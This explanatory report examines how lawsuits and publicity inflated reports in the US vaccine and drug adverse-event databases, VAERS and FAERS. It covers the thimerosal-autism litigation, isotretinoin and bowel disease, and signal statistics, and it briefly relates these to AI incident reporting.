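# Lawsuit-driven reports in open incident databases: what happened at VAERS and what it means for AI incident reporting

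## How open reporting systems work and what their reports can show

An open reporting system collects accounts of harm from anyone who chooses to send one, and enters them in a database without first checking that they are true. Specialists in drug safety also call this spontaneous or passive reporting. The United States has one such system for vaccines, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), and one for drugs, the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). Both publish their reports, so researchers, journalists and lawyers can count them. *Vaccine adverse event reporting system reporting source* (2006) showed that in the early 2000s many of the VAERS reports on a few conditions came from people suing over vaccines. Why that mattered depends on what a report can show even when no lawsuit is involved.

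### Why regulators take reports without proof

Before a vaccine or drug goes on sale, its maker usually tests it on thousands of people. A harm that affects one recipient in 10,000 will occur about once in a trial of 10,000, and nobody can tell a single case from coincidence. Many more cases appear once millions of people use the product, but someone who sees only one of them can't prove what caused it. A parent whose baby falls ill two days after a vaccination knows little more than the order of events. Finding out whether the vaccine was responsible requires comparing large groups of infants who did and did not receive it. A regulator that required proof with each report would therefore lose the reports that give it a reason to make that comparison.

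Long forms canduly discourage reporters, most of whom are volunteers. An archived FDA page, *Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) Database Information*, describes a balance between limiting that burden and getting enough data to produce "signal flags". In this field, a signal is a pattern in reports that justifies investigation but does not show that a product caused the harm.

VAERS began in 1990 as a result of the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) run it together. CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* explains that patients, relatives, health workers and manufacturers can all file reports, and that the law requires health workers and manufacturers to report certain events. VAERS accepts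 reports without judging whether the vaccine caused the event, and the Department of Health and Human Services' *Guide to Interpreting VAERS Data* encourages vaccine providers to report every adverse event after a vaccination, whether or not they think the vaccine was to blame. VAERS staff later try to obtain more information about serious reports, which include those of deaths, hospitalizations and permanent disabilities.

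FAERS works in much the same way. It holds reports of side effects and medication errors, along with complaints about product quality. FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* says that reporting is voluntary for health professionals and consumers. In 2026 the agency began to merge FAERS into a larger platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which also displays VAERS data. The platform replaces seven older databases that together received about 6 million reports a year, by FDA's count. The move does not make the reports stronger evidence, and FDA still warns users that nobody has verified the information and that it reflects only "the reporter's observations and opinions".

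The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025) sets an international minimum for the content of drug reports that companies send to regulators. Each report needs an adverse event or similar observation, a suspect product, an identifiable patient and an identifiable reporter, but it doesn't need evidence that the product caused the event. The guideline treats any spontaneously reported event as a suspected drug reaction, even if the reporter expressed no view about the cause, so coincidences reported in good faith also enter the files as suspected reactions.

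### RotaShield

The standard example of the system working is RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea in infants. It received its US license on August 31, 1998. In earlier trials, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, an obstruction in which one segment of bowel folds into another, compared with one of 4,633 unvaccinated infants. The rates were roughly 5 and 2 per 10,000, but with six cases in all, the difference was not statistically significant. The package insert listed intussusception as a possible reaction, and CDC's outside advisers on vaccines asked for surveillance once the vaccine was in use.

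CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (1999) describes the 15 reports VAERS had received by July 7, 1999, of intussusception in infants given the vaccine. Investigators telephoned the doctors and families, and X-ray evidence confirmed every case. Twelve of the infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose. Eight needed surgery, and all 15 recovered.

Whether 15 was a large number depended on how many cases would have occurred anyway. New York hospital records from before the vaccine gave a background rate of 51 hospitalizations per 100,000 infant-years (an infant-year is one infant followed for one year). The manufacturer estimated that doctors had given 1.5 million doses. One week after each dose comes to about 29,000 infant-years, and CDC calculated that 14 to 16 infants would develop the condition in that week by chance. VAERS held 11 cases that occurred within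 a week of vaccination among infants vaccinated in the period the dose figures covered, which was no more than expected by chance.

CDC did not find that reassuring, because VAERS receives reports of only some cases. If doctors had reported half of them, the true figure would have been 22. So the agency turned to places where researchers could look for cases themselves. At Northern California Kaiser Permanente, a large health system, they searched discharge records and X-ray logs. They found a rate of 45 per 100,000 infant-years among infants who had never had the vaccine and 314 among infants in the week after a dose. Minnesota's health department found a similar rate, 292, for the week after a dose. Both studies were small. The age-adjusted relative risk at Kaiser was 5.7, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 50, so the data were also consistent with no effect.

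CDC said these findings "suggest but do not establish" a causal link, and it recommended a pause on the basis of them. *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*, a later CDC account, dates the recommendation to July 16, 1999. Further studies were already under way. The archived CDC page *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* records that the advisory committee voted on October 22 to stop recommending the vaccine because of its association with intussusception, and that the manufacturer withdrew it the same month.

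The physician Jake Scott, writing in CIDRAP's *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries* (2026), credits the success to the follow-up studies that compared vaccinated infants with unvaccinated ones. The numbers support his view. The VAERS count alone could not have settled the question either way. The 15 reports gave researchers a reason to investigate and suggested that they focus on the first week after a dose.

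### Why a count is not a rate

CDC could do its calculation for RotaShield only because it had an estimate of the doses given. This was the denominator, the number of people or uses exposed to a product. If doctors had given 150,000 doses instead of 1.5 million, chance would have accounted for one or two cases, and 11 would have been alarming. The number of recipients is not available for most vaccines, although CDC names the COVID-19 emergency as an exception. Without a denominator, 500 reports about one product and 50 about another may mean only that ten times as many people use the first.

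The numerator is no more reliable. People report only a small fraction of adverse events, and that fraction varies by type of harm. HHS gives the example of a sore arm, which is common after injections but seldom reported, whereas people are more likely to report something serious and unexpected, especially if it happens soon after the shot. The same guide points out that infants receive most of their vaccines between 2 and 6 months of age, when the risk of seizures and sudden infant death is highest anyway. Some of those events will occur in the days after a vaccination even if the vaccine doesn't cause them.

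Reporting systems also collect duplicates, because a hospital, a patient and a manufacturer may each report the same illness and each may send updates. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 22 years of FAERS data after removing 4.1 million duplicate rows out of 24.8 million. Some repeats remained, because one case that arrives through several channels can get several case numbers. Among 12,392 records with a usable date of onset, 1,215 matched another on drug, dates, sex and country. The VAERS public files contained only the first report for each patient, vaccine and dose until May 8, 2025. They now include later reports too, so a simple count of rows will show an increase that doesn't come from additional illness.

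Even a clean count of reports can change over time for reasons unrelated to safety. Reports tend to rise just after a product reaches the market and then fall, a pattern known as the Weber effect. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* lists this effect among the biases of FAERS. News coverage also affects the number of reports. The CDC warns in its guidance that when more people hear about side effects, they may report any health problem that follows a vaccination, which makes real patterns harder to find.

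### The proportional reporting ratio

Since analysts seldom know how many people took a drug, they compare reports with other reports. The simplest such measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR): the share of a product's reports that mention a given harm, divided by that share for all other products. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed it on data from the Yellow Card scheme, Britain's open system for drugs. If *a* of a drug's reports mention the harm and *b* do not, and if *c* and *d* are the same two numbers for all other products, then

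PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

In an invented example, a drug has 1,000 reports, 10 of which mention a certain condition. All other products together have 100,000 reports, and 1,000 of those mention it. A law firm then files 100 more reports of the condition in people who took the drug, all about illnesses from years ago that nobody had reported.

| | Reports of the condition | All reports | Share | PRR |
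|---|---|---|---|---|
| All other products | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1% | – |
| The drug, before | 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 1 |
| The drug, after 100 lawyer-filed reports | 110 | 1,100 | 10% | 10 |

The PRR rises from 1, which means nothing unusual, to 10, though nobody new was harmed. Evans and colleagues proposed that a signal should have at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value (a test of whether chance could explain the gap) of at least 4. In this example, 11 extra reports are enough to meet all three conditions. Extra reports can also lower the PRR. If 1,000 people reported a sore throat after taking the drug, the original condition's PRR would drop from 1 to 0.5, and the drug would look safer even though that condition was as common as before. Many reports about one product also change the comparison group for every other product, which can hide real signals for those products.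 This effect is called masking.

The PRR is still useful for deciding what deserves a closer look. Evans and colleagues tried it on 15 newly marketed drugs with many reports and got 481 signals. Of these, 70% were already known side effects, so the method did pick out real reactions. Another 13% were probably due to the disease under treatment. The remaining 17%, about 80 signals, needed further evaluation, and that was few enough for people to work through. The PRR cannot measure risk, because its formula doesn't include the number of people exposed.

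Litigation can distort a ratio even more than in the invented example. Qi and colleagues studied FAERS reports of osteonecrosis, the death of bone tissue, outside the jaw in people taking tenofovir disoproxil, an antiviral drug that was the subject of mass litigation in the United States over bone and kidney injuries. They used the reporting odds ratio, which is similar to the PRR and is calculated as (a × d) / (b × c). The ratio was 157.9 across all reporters but 6.33 among health professionals alone. Of the 7,027 cases, 5,937 were coded as reported by a lawyer and 148 came from health professionals. In Japan's database, with 18 cases, the ratio was 10.5. The litigation seems to have inflated the American figure about 25-fold, but it would be a mistake to dismiss the whole signal as an artifact of the lawsuits. A ratio of 6 is still a signal by the usual standards, though part of it may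 reflect HIV itself, which is linked to the same bone damage.

### Reports that lawsuits bring in

Stimulated reporting is a rise in reports that comes from publicity, lawsuits, campaigns or payment rather than from more harm. The drug-safety guideline that the European Medicines Agency adopted in 2025 lists litigation among the causes, along with media coverage and warning letters to doctors. Under the guideline, companies should handle stimulated reports as ordinary spontaneous ones, so the recorded report type does not distinguish them. The narrower term "litigation-associated report" means a report, true or false, filed by a lawyer, or by or for someone pursuing a legal claim.

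Arguments about such reports often fail to distinguish four things that need different remedies. Suppose a drug is the subject of a lawsuit over liver failure.

- A report prompted by the lawsuit. A woman who had liver failure two years ago sees a law firm's advertisement, remembers that she was taking the drug, and files a report herself. No lawyer has touched it, and the database lists her as a consumer. Her account may be accurate in every detail, and without the advertisement the regulator might never have heard of her.
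- A report filed by a lawyer. Here the sender is the patient's legal representative. FAERS has an occupation code for lawyers, but the international guideline counts a legal representative as a consumer. The illness may be real, and the lawyer may have better medical records than the patient does.
- A false report. The liver failure never happened, or the patient never took the drug. This needs no lawsuit. HHS's *What is VAERS and what does it do* mentions a man whose deliberately false report went into VAERS, and adds that it would still be there if he had not removed it himself.
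- A report that is true but wrong about the cause. The patient took the drug and her liver failed, but a virus was responsible. Nobody has lied. CDC says that most events reported to VAERS turn out, after investigation, to have no association with vaccination, and most of those reports presumably belong here.

One report can fit several of these descriptions. For example, a lawyer may file a truthful account of an illness that the drug did not cause, for a client who came forward because of an advertisement. Knowing who sent a report, or why, does not establish that the events it describes happened, and even confirming those events does not show what caused them. A fact-checker with the medical file could catch the invented liver failure but would accept the one caused by a virus, because only a comparison between groups can correct a mistake about cause.

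A label for lawyers misses some of the reports that a lawsuit brings in. Qi and colleagues note that cases recruited by law firms also reach FAERS through consumers and manufacturers, often with the reporter's occupation left blank, so the lawyer code gives only a lower bound on the number of lawsuit-driven reports. Of their 47 osteonecrosis signals, 46 remained when they dropped every report with that code, and 35 remained when they kept only reports from health professionals. Some of that difference may reflect the smaller number of reports left, and the stricter filter also discards every report from patients who reported without a doctor's help.

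The public can now also report harms from AI systems to archives such as the AI Incident Database, to some governments and to AI companies. People are suing over AI products, so these channels may come to face the same pressures as VAERS and FAERS.

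## VAERS and the thimerosal lawsuits

In the late 1990s, American parents began hearing two theories that linked vaccines to autism, and thousands of families later filed injury claims based on one or both. Some of these families, or their lawyers, also sent reports to VAERS. Critics of the lawsuits have since cited the episode as a case of lawyers corrupting an open database, an account that the evidence partly supports.

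### How the claims arose

One theory was that MMR, the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella, might lead to autism. The British physician Andrew Wakefield and colleagues suggested this in a paper published in *The Lancet* in February 1998. A later investigation found credible evidence of research misconduct, according to *Quantifying the effect of Wakefield et al. (1998) on skepticism* (Motta and Stecula, 2021). The journal retracted the paper in 2010. No credible evidence of a link has appeared since, according to *Knowledge and Misinformation Regarding Autism Risk Factors*, a paper about a survey of US adults.

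The other theory concerned thimerosal, a preservative that is about half ethylmercury by weight. MMR never contained it, but more than 30 other licensed vaccines did. *Thimerosal-Containing Vaccines and Autistic Spectrum Disorder* (Parker, Schwartz and colleagues, 2004) describes how it became a public issue. In 1998 FDA added up the mercury in the vaccines an infant could receive by six months and found that the total might exceed an Environmental Protection Agency guideline. That guideline was for a different compound, methylmercury, taken by mouth, and it included a tenfold safety margin. Even so, in July 1999 the US Public Health Service and the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended removing thimerosal as a precaution. By 2001 manufacturers had stopped using it as a preservative in all routine childhood vaccines except some flu vaccines.

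Families who blamed either vaccine ingredient could seek compensation from the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, a federal program funded by a tax on vaccines. Claims are filed against the government and decided by officials called special masters at the US Court of Federal Claims. Families do not have to prove that anyone was at fault, but they must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused the injury. By March 2006, families had filed about 4,700 autism claims, according to the minutes of the Advisory Commission on Childhood Vaccines (2006), which advises the government on the program.

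The court could not hear thousands of nearly identical arguments about mercury one at a time, so on July 3, 2002, it set up the Omnibus Autism Proceeding, in which a committee of the families' lawyers would use a few test cases to argue the general question of cause. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims' *The Autism Proceedings* lists the three theories the committee proposed: that MMR and thimerosal together cause autism, that thimerosal alone does, and that MMR alone does. The committee later dropped the third theory because it had already presented most of the evidence for it in the cases about the combination.

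### The 2006 count

Michael Goodman and James Nordin were the first to measure how many VAERS reports came from litigation. Their paper, *Vaccine adverse event reporting system reporting source*, appeared in *Pediatrics* in February 2006. They downloaded the public VAERS files in July 2004 and analyzed reports from 1990 through 2003.

Orac (2006), in *How vaccine litigation distorts the VAERS database*, described the search. (Orac is the pen name of the surgeon David Gorski, a fierce critic of the Geiers, who are discussed below.) Goodman and Nordin looked for records containing "thimerosal", "mercury" or "autism", especially alongside words such as "lawyer", "attorney", "legal" or "litigate". They excluded records in which "legal" appeared only in "legal guardian", as well as allergic reactions to thimerosal, which doctors had known about for years. Because a word search can pick up irrelevant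 records, they reviewed all the cases involving the six most common complaints in the litigation reports: overdose, neuropathy (nerve damage), autism, mental retardation, joint pain and speech disorder.

| | Earlier year | 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Litigation-associated reports, leaving out Lyme disease vaccine | 7 (2000) | 213 |
| Their share of autism reports | 0% (1999) | 35% |
| Their share of thimerosal reports, leaving out allergies | 0% (2000) | 87% |

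In 2002 litigation also accounted for half the reports of mental retardation. Litigation-associated reports fell to 108 in 2003, but Goodman and Nordin attributed the drop to delays in preparing the public files.

Shares this large can completely change a trend. If 35% of the autism reports in 2002 came from litigation, the total for the year was about one and a half times what it would have been without them. For thimerosal reports, with a litigation share of 87%, the total was nearly eight times what it would have been. These multiples assume that none of the litigation reports would have been sent without a legal claim, but some would have been. Still, a plot of thimerosal reports by year would have shown a steep rise after 2000, and most of that rise would have come from litigation.

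The figure of 213 leaves out the Lyme disease vaccine, whose recipients were suing over joint pain and other complaints. VAERS had received 905 reports about that vaccine by July 2000, and joint pain was the most common complaint, according to *Adverse event reports following vaccination for Lyme disease*. Those reports deserved attention whether or not the senders had lawyers, because the clinical trial had tried to exclude people with joint swelling or musculoskeletal pain and so could not establish how the vaccine would affect them.

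Goodman and Nordin thought their count was too low because VAERS staff at CDC had told them that the compensation program also generated reports, which they could not identify in the public files. If even half of the 4,700 autism claims led to a report, the search missed most of those reports. But nobody has published a comparison of the claimant list with the database, and Orac thought privacy rules would probably prevent one.

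### How much of VAERS was affected

Litigation-associated reports were a small share of VAERS as a whole. VAERS received 128,717 reports from 1991 through 2001, by CDC's count, or about 11,700 a year. The 213 litigation-associated reports that Goodman and Nordin found equal less than 2% of that average. Even if they found only one such report in five, the true share would be about 9%. Lawyers or their clients did supply a large part of the reports on a few subjects that few other people were reporting, but a researcher interested in fever after flu shots would hardly have noticed. Some commentators nonetheless wrote as if the whole database were unreliable. The legal blog Overlawyered, for example, headed its 2006 post on the study *A vaccine database, contaminated*.

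Publicity had also stimulated autism reports before lawsuits seem to have done so. Parker and colleagues found that these reports increased markedly in the second half of 1999 and in 2000, just after the advice on thimerosal. Goodman and Nordin's search found no litigation-associated autism reports in 1999 and, excluding those on Lyme vaccine, only seven litigation-associated reports of any kind in 2000.

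Motta and Stecula found a similar effect after the 1998 MMR paper. They took 74,850 MMR reports filed from 1990 to 2019 and tested for a sudden change in the monthly number when the paper came out. Reports rose by about 70 a month, which would be roughly 840 a year, or four times the number of litigation-associated reports in 2002. To check whether reporting had become easier or more popular for all vaccines at that time, they ran the same test on a childhood vaccine the paper had not implicated, the one against *Haemophilus influenzae* type b, and found no significant jump. They could not tell whether the news influenced parents directly or made doctors more alert to possible side effects.

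VAERS also began accepting reports over the internet in the peak year, on March 22, 2002 (Haber, Iskander and colleagues, 2011). The change was meant to prepare for wider use of smallpox and anthrax vaccines, but it made filing easier for everyone, including law offices. It may explain part of the rise in the number of reports, but it can't explain why litigation's share of thimerosal reports rose from zero to 87%, unless law offices adopted the web form much faster than other people did.

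### Who filed the reports

Goodman said of the findings that "lawyers are manipulating this system to show increases" that came from litigation. The vaccine specialist Paul Offit went further in his 2008 book *Autism's False Prophets*, writing that autism reports came from personal-injury lawyers, not from parents, doctors or nurses.

The count does not fully support either statement. Even in 2002, about two-thirds of autism reports had no detectable connection with litigation. A word search can't establish who sent the rest. The word "attorney" might appear because an attorney wrote the report, or because a mother mentioned having hired one. Some reports came through the compensation program. The text of a report also seldom reveals the sender's motive. A lawyer might have wanted to push up the numbers, or might have been reporting a client's injury to the agency that asks for such reports.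 Goodman and Nordin raised what they called "possible misuse of VAERS in the litigation process", but their data could not show whether any misuse was intentional.

Litigation-associated reports are hard to separate from the rest, as one mother's account to the news agency UPI in 2005 shows. VAERS had sent her follow-up cards for two years about her daughter, Carmen. When the first card described Carmen as mentally retarded, she had the record changed to autistic. She had also filed a claim with the compensation program, but a search would class her report as litigation-associated only if somebody had happened to type a legal word into it. She also said that a friend's doctor had refused to report seizures that began about ten days after an MMR shot, although the vaccine's leaflet mentioned seizures at that interval. If doctors refuse to report, families have to do it themselves or find somebody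 else who will.

Parents were already filing VAERS reports before the litigation peak. For *Vaccine risk perception among reporters of autism after vaccination*, Woo, Ball and colleagues (2004) interviewed 124 parents who had reported autism or a related disorder to VAERS between 1990 and 2001. The Communication Initiative's summary of the results, published under the same title, gives the parents' reasons for suspecting a vaccine. Parents could give more than one reason.

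| Reason for suspecting a vaccine | Share of parents |
|---|---|
| Symptoms began soon after vaccination | 31.5% |
| Magazine or newspaper articles | 24.2% |
| Nurses or doctors | 21% |
| The internet | 19.4% |
| Family or friends | 14.9% |
| Consumer advocacy groups | 11.3% |

Two-thirds of these parents reported between August 1999 and July 2001, the two years after the thimerosal advice. Several reported symptoms that had begun many years earlier. Parents who reported later were also more likely to cite the timing of the symptoms. News coverage may have led them to look back at the sequence of events and see a connection they had not seen at the time.

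Judging by the interviews, most of these parents almost certainly believed what they reported. Of those interviewed, 86% thought thimerosal or mercury had contributed to their child's condition, and 78% blamed MMR. They rated the CDC's trustworthiness at 5.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.5 among the general public, and only 15% considered immunization extremely important for children's health. But the survey covers reports only up to 2001, so it can't show who filed in 2002.

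The families had other points in their favor. Anyone can file a VAERS report, so lawyers who filed for clients broke no rule. In 2001 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, had found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between thimerosal and developmental disorders, and federal health officials had just asked for the preservative's removal. A parent who suspected thimerosal in 2002 was taking a side on a question that the government's own advisers had left open. Robert Krakow, a lawyer for more than 100 families and the father of an autistic boy, told the ABA Journal in *The Immune Response*, "We didn't start out as being anti-vaccine."

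Suspicion of vaccines also came before the publicity. In September 2005 UPI described 83 VAERS reports from years before the public alarm that linked autism to vaccination. One report, from 1992, described a one-year-old who developed a fever and "autistic behaviors" on the day of an MMR shot. Such reports show that lawyers and journalists did not invent the association. But coincidence would also produce them, because children receive MMR at about the age when parents first notice the signs of autism. Offit told the ABA Journal that with thousands of new diagnoses a year, some were bound to follow soon after a vaccination.

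### The Incredible Hulk

James Laidler, an Oregon anesthesiologist with autistic sons, filed the best-known false report in VAERS. He had once promoted alternative treatments for autism but later rejected them. To test the system, he reported that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk, and VAERS accepted the report.

In a July 2005 account quoted by PolitiFact, Laidler also said that a VAERS representative noticed the report and contacted him. They discussed the limitations of the database, and the representative asked for permission to delete the record. Laidler agreed. Overlawyered repeated the Hulk story but left out the call, so its readers could easily conclude that nobody at VAERS ever looked at the reports.

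The staff caught the joke because it was absurd, but only after the report had entered the database, and they asked Laidler before removing it. A made-up report of autism in a two-year-old would have looked like hundreds of others. The lawsuit reports differed from Laidler's test because most of them probably described real children who had been vaccinated and diagnosed, even if the vaccine did not cause their condition.

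### From VAERS reports to court evidence

Mark Geier, a physician, and his son David published studies based on VAERS reports. Their first paper on thimerosal and autism, published in 2003, compared reports about two versions of DTaP, a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The version with thimerosal was given from 1992 to 2000, and the version without it from 1997 to 2000. The Geiers found 18 reports of autism after the vaccine with thimerosal and one after the vaccine without it. After adjusting for the number of children they thought had received each, they calculated that autism was 6.0 times as common after the vaccine with thimerosal.

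Parker and colleagues found that this ratio depended heavily on the single autism report in the comparison group. With two reports, it would have been 3.0 and no longer statistically significant. Nobody had confirmed the diagnoses, and the children's average age was 1.7 years, too young for doctors to diagnose autism reliably. The Geiers' theory was about a child's total exposure to thimerosal, which they could not know because VAERS records cover only the shots a child received at one visit and in the four weeks before it. They also did not explain where they got the number of children who had received each manufacturer's vaccine, which CDC publishes only as combined totals.

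Publicity made the comparison even less reliable. Parents and doctors who had heard about thimerosal would be more likely to report autism in a child who had received it. The Geiers used reports made through 2000, so their data included the surge that followed the July 1999 advice but ended just before the surge in litigation-associated reports. Goodman and Nordin noted that nobody could measure the effect of litigation on existing studies, because those studies did not describe which reports they had included. Goodman and Nordin's own counts suggest the effect was small in the Geiers' 2003 work.

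Later work was more exposed to litigation-associated reports. Geier, Hooker and colleagues (2013), in *A two-phase study evaluating the relationship between Thimerosal-containing vaccine administration*, again used VAERS for the first step of an argument against thimerosal. They compared two groups of autism reports, one of 38 and one of 17, after vaccines given from 1998 through 2000. Many of the children vaccinated in those years would have reached the usual age of diagnosis between 2001 and 2003, when litigation-associated reports were most common. The second step used other data, so the paper does not depend on VAERS alone.

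In a 2006 paper, the Geiers disclosed that Mark Geier had been an expert witness and consultant in vaccine cases, both in the compensation program and in civil lawsuits, and that David Geier had been a consultant in the program. According to Orac, people suing over vaccines often cited the pair's VAERS studies. A family's VAERS report could therefore be counted in a journal article that was later cited in court, where the article could look more authoritative than the family's own statement.

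Medical records created a similar problem. In February 2006 a judge of the Court of Federal Claims overturned the dismissal of a vaccine claim outside the autism proceeding, relying on notes in the patient's records that mentioned a possible link to the vaccine. A Justice Department lawyer, whose office had opposed the claim, told the Advisory Commission on Childhood Vaccines that doctors sometimes just write down what a patient tells them. The lawyer expected that the government would have to question doctors about such notes in future.

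Overlawyered described a circle in which lawyers send their clients' cases to VAERS, the count rises, and the rise leads to more litigation. Litigation did bring in reports, researchers published studies of VAERS reports, and one of those researchers testified for claimants. But the first of the studies used data from before the litigation surge, and nobody has shown that rising VAERS counts persuaded more families to sue. News coverage and the official advice on thimerosal would have been enough to persuade them. By early 2006 new autism claims were falling, and the Justice Department expected fewer than 20 a month by the autumn.

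### Controlled studies and the test cases

Other researchers avoided the problem of who chooses to report by using the health records of whole groups of children. They could compare children who had received more thimerosal with those who had received less, whether or not anyone suspected a vaccine. Parker and colleagues reviewed ten epidemiological studies published by 2004, seven of which followed individual children. Three of those seven reported a link between thimerosal and autism, and all three were by the Geiers and used overlapping VAERS data. The other four found no link. They used Danish national registries, two sets of British health records, and the records of three American health plans.

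In May 2004 the Institute of Medicine committee concluded that the evidence favored rejecting a causal link between autism and either MMR or thimerosal, a question it had left open three years earlier. The Institute of Medicine's *Immunization Safety Review* (2004) explains that this was the strongest negative finding the committee's scale allowed, because proving the complete absence of an effect is virtually impossible. The committee gave most weight to epidemiological studies, and it put those that relied on passive reporting systems such as VAERS in a separate category.

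Parents' groups did not accept the result. The National Autism Association complained that the committee had relied heavily on a CDC database, according to Infection Control Today's *National Autism Association Says Institute of Medicine Report on Autism and Vaccines* (2004). A later paper, *Methodological Issues and Evidence of Malfeasance in Research*, criticized six studies that it argued CDC had some control over. Some of these had found *less* autism among children with more thimerosal, which the paper took as a sign of faulty methods. Such a finding is a fair reason to examine a study closely, since few people believe that mercury prevents autism. CDC also had an interest in the outcome, and two of the four members of Parker's team worked there. But faults in those studies would not make the Geiers' figures reliable, because the figures rested on unchecked reports and on numbers of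 recipients that nobody could trace. The families' lawyers obtained permission for two of their own experts to analyze CDC's thimerosal data.

The special masters then heard both sides at length. The record for the three test cases on MMR and thimerosal together included 939 medical articles (an ordinary vaccine case has about ten), 50 expert reports, and testimony from 28 experts. On February 12, 2009, the special masters rejected all three claims. On March 12, 2010, they rejected the three claims that blamed thimerosal alone. The families in the 2009 cases asked judges of the U.S. Court of Federal Claims to review the decisions, and the judges upheld every one. Two families then appealed to the Federal Circuit and lost.

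## Drug reports filed by lawyers: isotretinoin and the dispute over how much they distort

Goodman and Nordin had to search the text of VAERS reports for words such as "attorney". Lawyers' reports are easier to find in FAERS, the drug database, because it has a code for the reporter's occupation. Researchers have used that code to count lawyers' reports and to recalculate safety signals without them. They agree that lawyers file most of the reports for a few drugs, but disagree about how much this interferes with the search for side effects.

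### Isotretinoin and inflammatory bowel disease

Isotretinoin (brand name Accutane) is an acne drug that the FDA approved in 1982. Nobody disputes that it can cause severe birth defects, but the lawsuits discussed here were about inflammatory bowel disease (IBD), a chronic inflammation of the gut whose main forms are Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis.

Stobaugh and colleagues (2013), in *Alleged isotretinoin-associated inflammatory bowel disease*, searched 3,338,835 FAERS cases from 2003 to 2011 for IBD in people who had taken isotretinoin for acne, and found 2,214 cases. Lawyers had reported 1,944 of them (87.8%), physicians 132 (6.0%) and consumers 112 (5.1%). Across all drugs in the same period, lawyers had filed 87,905 of 2,451,314 reports (3.6%), so their share of the isotretinoin cases was about 24 times their share overall. The team did not check the accuracy of the reports, so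 the count shows only who filed them.

Later data make the connection with the lawsuits clearer. *Signal mining and analysis of adverse events associated with Isotretinoin* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) covered FAERS from 2004 to September 2024 and found 5,278 reports of IBD, 85% of them from lawyers. Of these reports, 4,526 arrived between 2009 and 2014, when people were suing the manufacturers in several high-profile cases. In those six years IBD appeared in nearly a third of all isotretinoin reports. Since 2018 FDA has received fewer than ten reports of IBD a year, although it still receives more than 2,000 reports a year about the drug. The fall is probably too steep to be explained by doctors no longer reporting a side effect they thought FDA already knew about, though some may have stopped for that reason.

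Plaintiffs also used adverse event reports as evidence in court. Schachtman Law's *Disproportionality Analyses Misused by Lawsuit Industry* describes one example. Its author, Nathan Schachtman, is a defense lawyer, and "lawsuit industry" is his name for the other side. An expert named Madigan had calculated how often reports linked Accutane with Crohn's disease, and called the result a "striking signal of disproportionality" and evidence of a strong association. The New Jersey Supreme Court found his opinions unreliable. Schachtman himself objects that such a calculation can only show an association between *reports* of the drug and *reports* of the disease. He is correct, and the problem is worse when lawyers have filed most of the reports, because the result then partly reflects the same litigation it is used to support.

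### The signal inflation factor

Stobaugh and colleagues measured the distortion with the signal inflation factor, which is the PRR calculated from all reports divided by the PRR calculated without the lawyers' reports. For isotretinoin and IBD the factor was 5.82, meaning that the lawyers' reports made the PRR almost six times as high. Removing those reports cuts the number of cases from 2,214 to 270, a factor of 8.2. The PRR probably changed less than the case count because the total number of isotretinoin reports also fell.

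Nicholas Schluterman and Sheila Weiss Smith of the University of Maryland, Baltimore, had applied the same idea to other drugs. According to Pharma Manufacturing's *Celebrex Vexed* (2011), they found a factor of 2.86 for the painkiller celecoxib (Celebrex) and heart disorders. The factor was 2.19 for alosetron (Lotronex), a drug for irritable bowel syndrome, and disorders in which the gut moves too little. Schluterman considered 2 an important cutoff because a factor above that would lift a PRR of 1 over the usual threshold for a signal. A factor of 5.82 would lift even a PRR of 0.35 over that threshold.

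A high factor doesn't show that lawyers' reports created a signal, because that also depends on the drug's PRR without those reports. A drug with a PRR of 1.5 needs a factor of only 1.4 to cross the signal threshold. By contrast, the signal for tenofovir disoproxil and bone death shrank but did not disappear when Qi and colleagues kept only health professionals' reports.

Judging by Chen and colleagues' figures, the isotretinoin signal would also have survived the removal of lawyers' reports. They calculated a PRR of 558 for IBD, and without the 4,483 reports from lawyers, the other 795 still produce a PRR above 80. Some of those 795 probably came from the lawsuits as well, and some doctors may have reported IBD because they had heard about the litigation. An analyst who deleted every report with a lawyer code would still have seen an enormous signal and needed a different kind of evidence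 to find out whether it was real.

### What controlled studies found

Gupta, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *Isotretinoin Does Not Increase the Risk of Inflammatory Bowel Disease*, used medical records from TriNetX, a network that pools data from many health systems. They matched 61,894 acne patients who had taken isotretinoin with the same number who had not, and followed them for 6 to 10 years. They also matched patients on earlier antibiotic use, which may have biased previous studies.

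| Outcome | Hazard ratio, isotretinoin against no isotretinoin | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| IBD | 0.88 | 0.49–1.57 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 1.05 | 0.78–1.41 |
| Crohn's disease | 0.69 | 0.51–0.94 |

A hazard ratio of 1 means the two groups developed the disease at the same rate. The IBD figure is consistent with anything from half the risk to a 57% higher risk, so the study can't rule out a moderate effect. Oddly, this interval is wider than those for the two main forms of the disease, though the IBD figure presumably includes their cases. The lower rate of Crohn's disease could mean that isotretinoin protects against it, or that doctors avoided prescribing the drug to patients with early bowel symptoms. JDD, the dermatology journal that published the study, called the findings "reassuring but not definitive".

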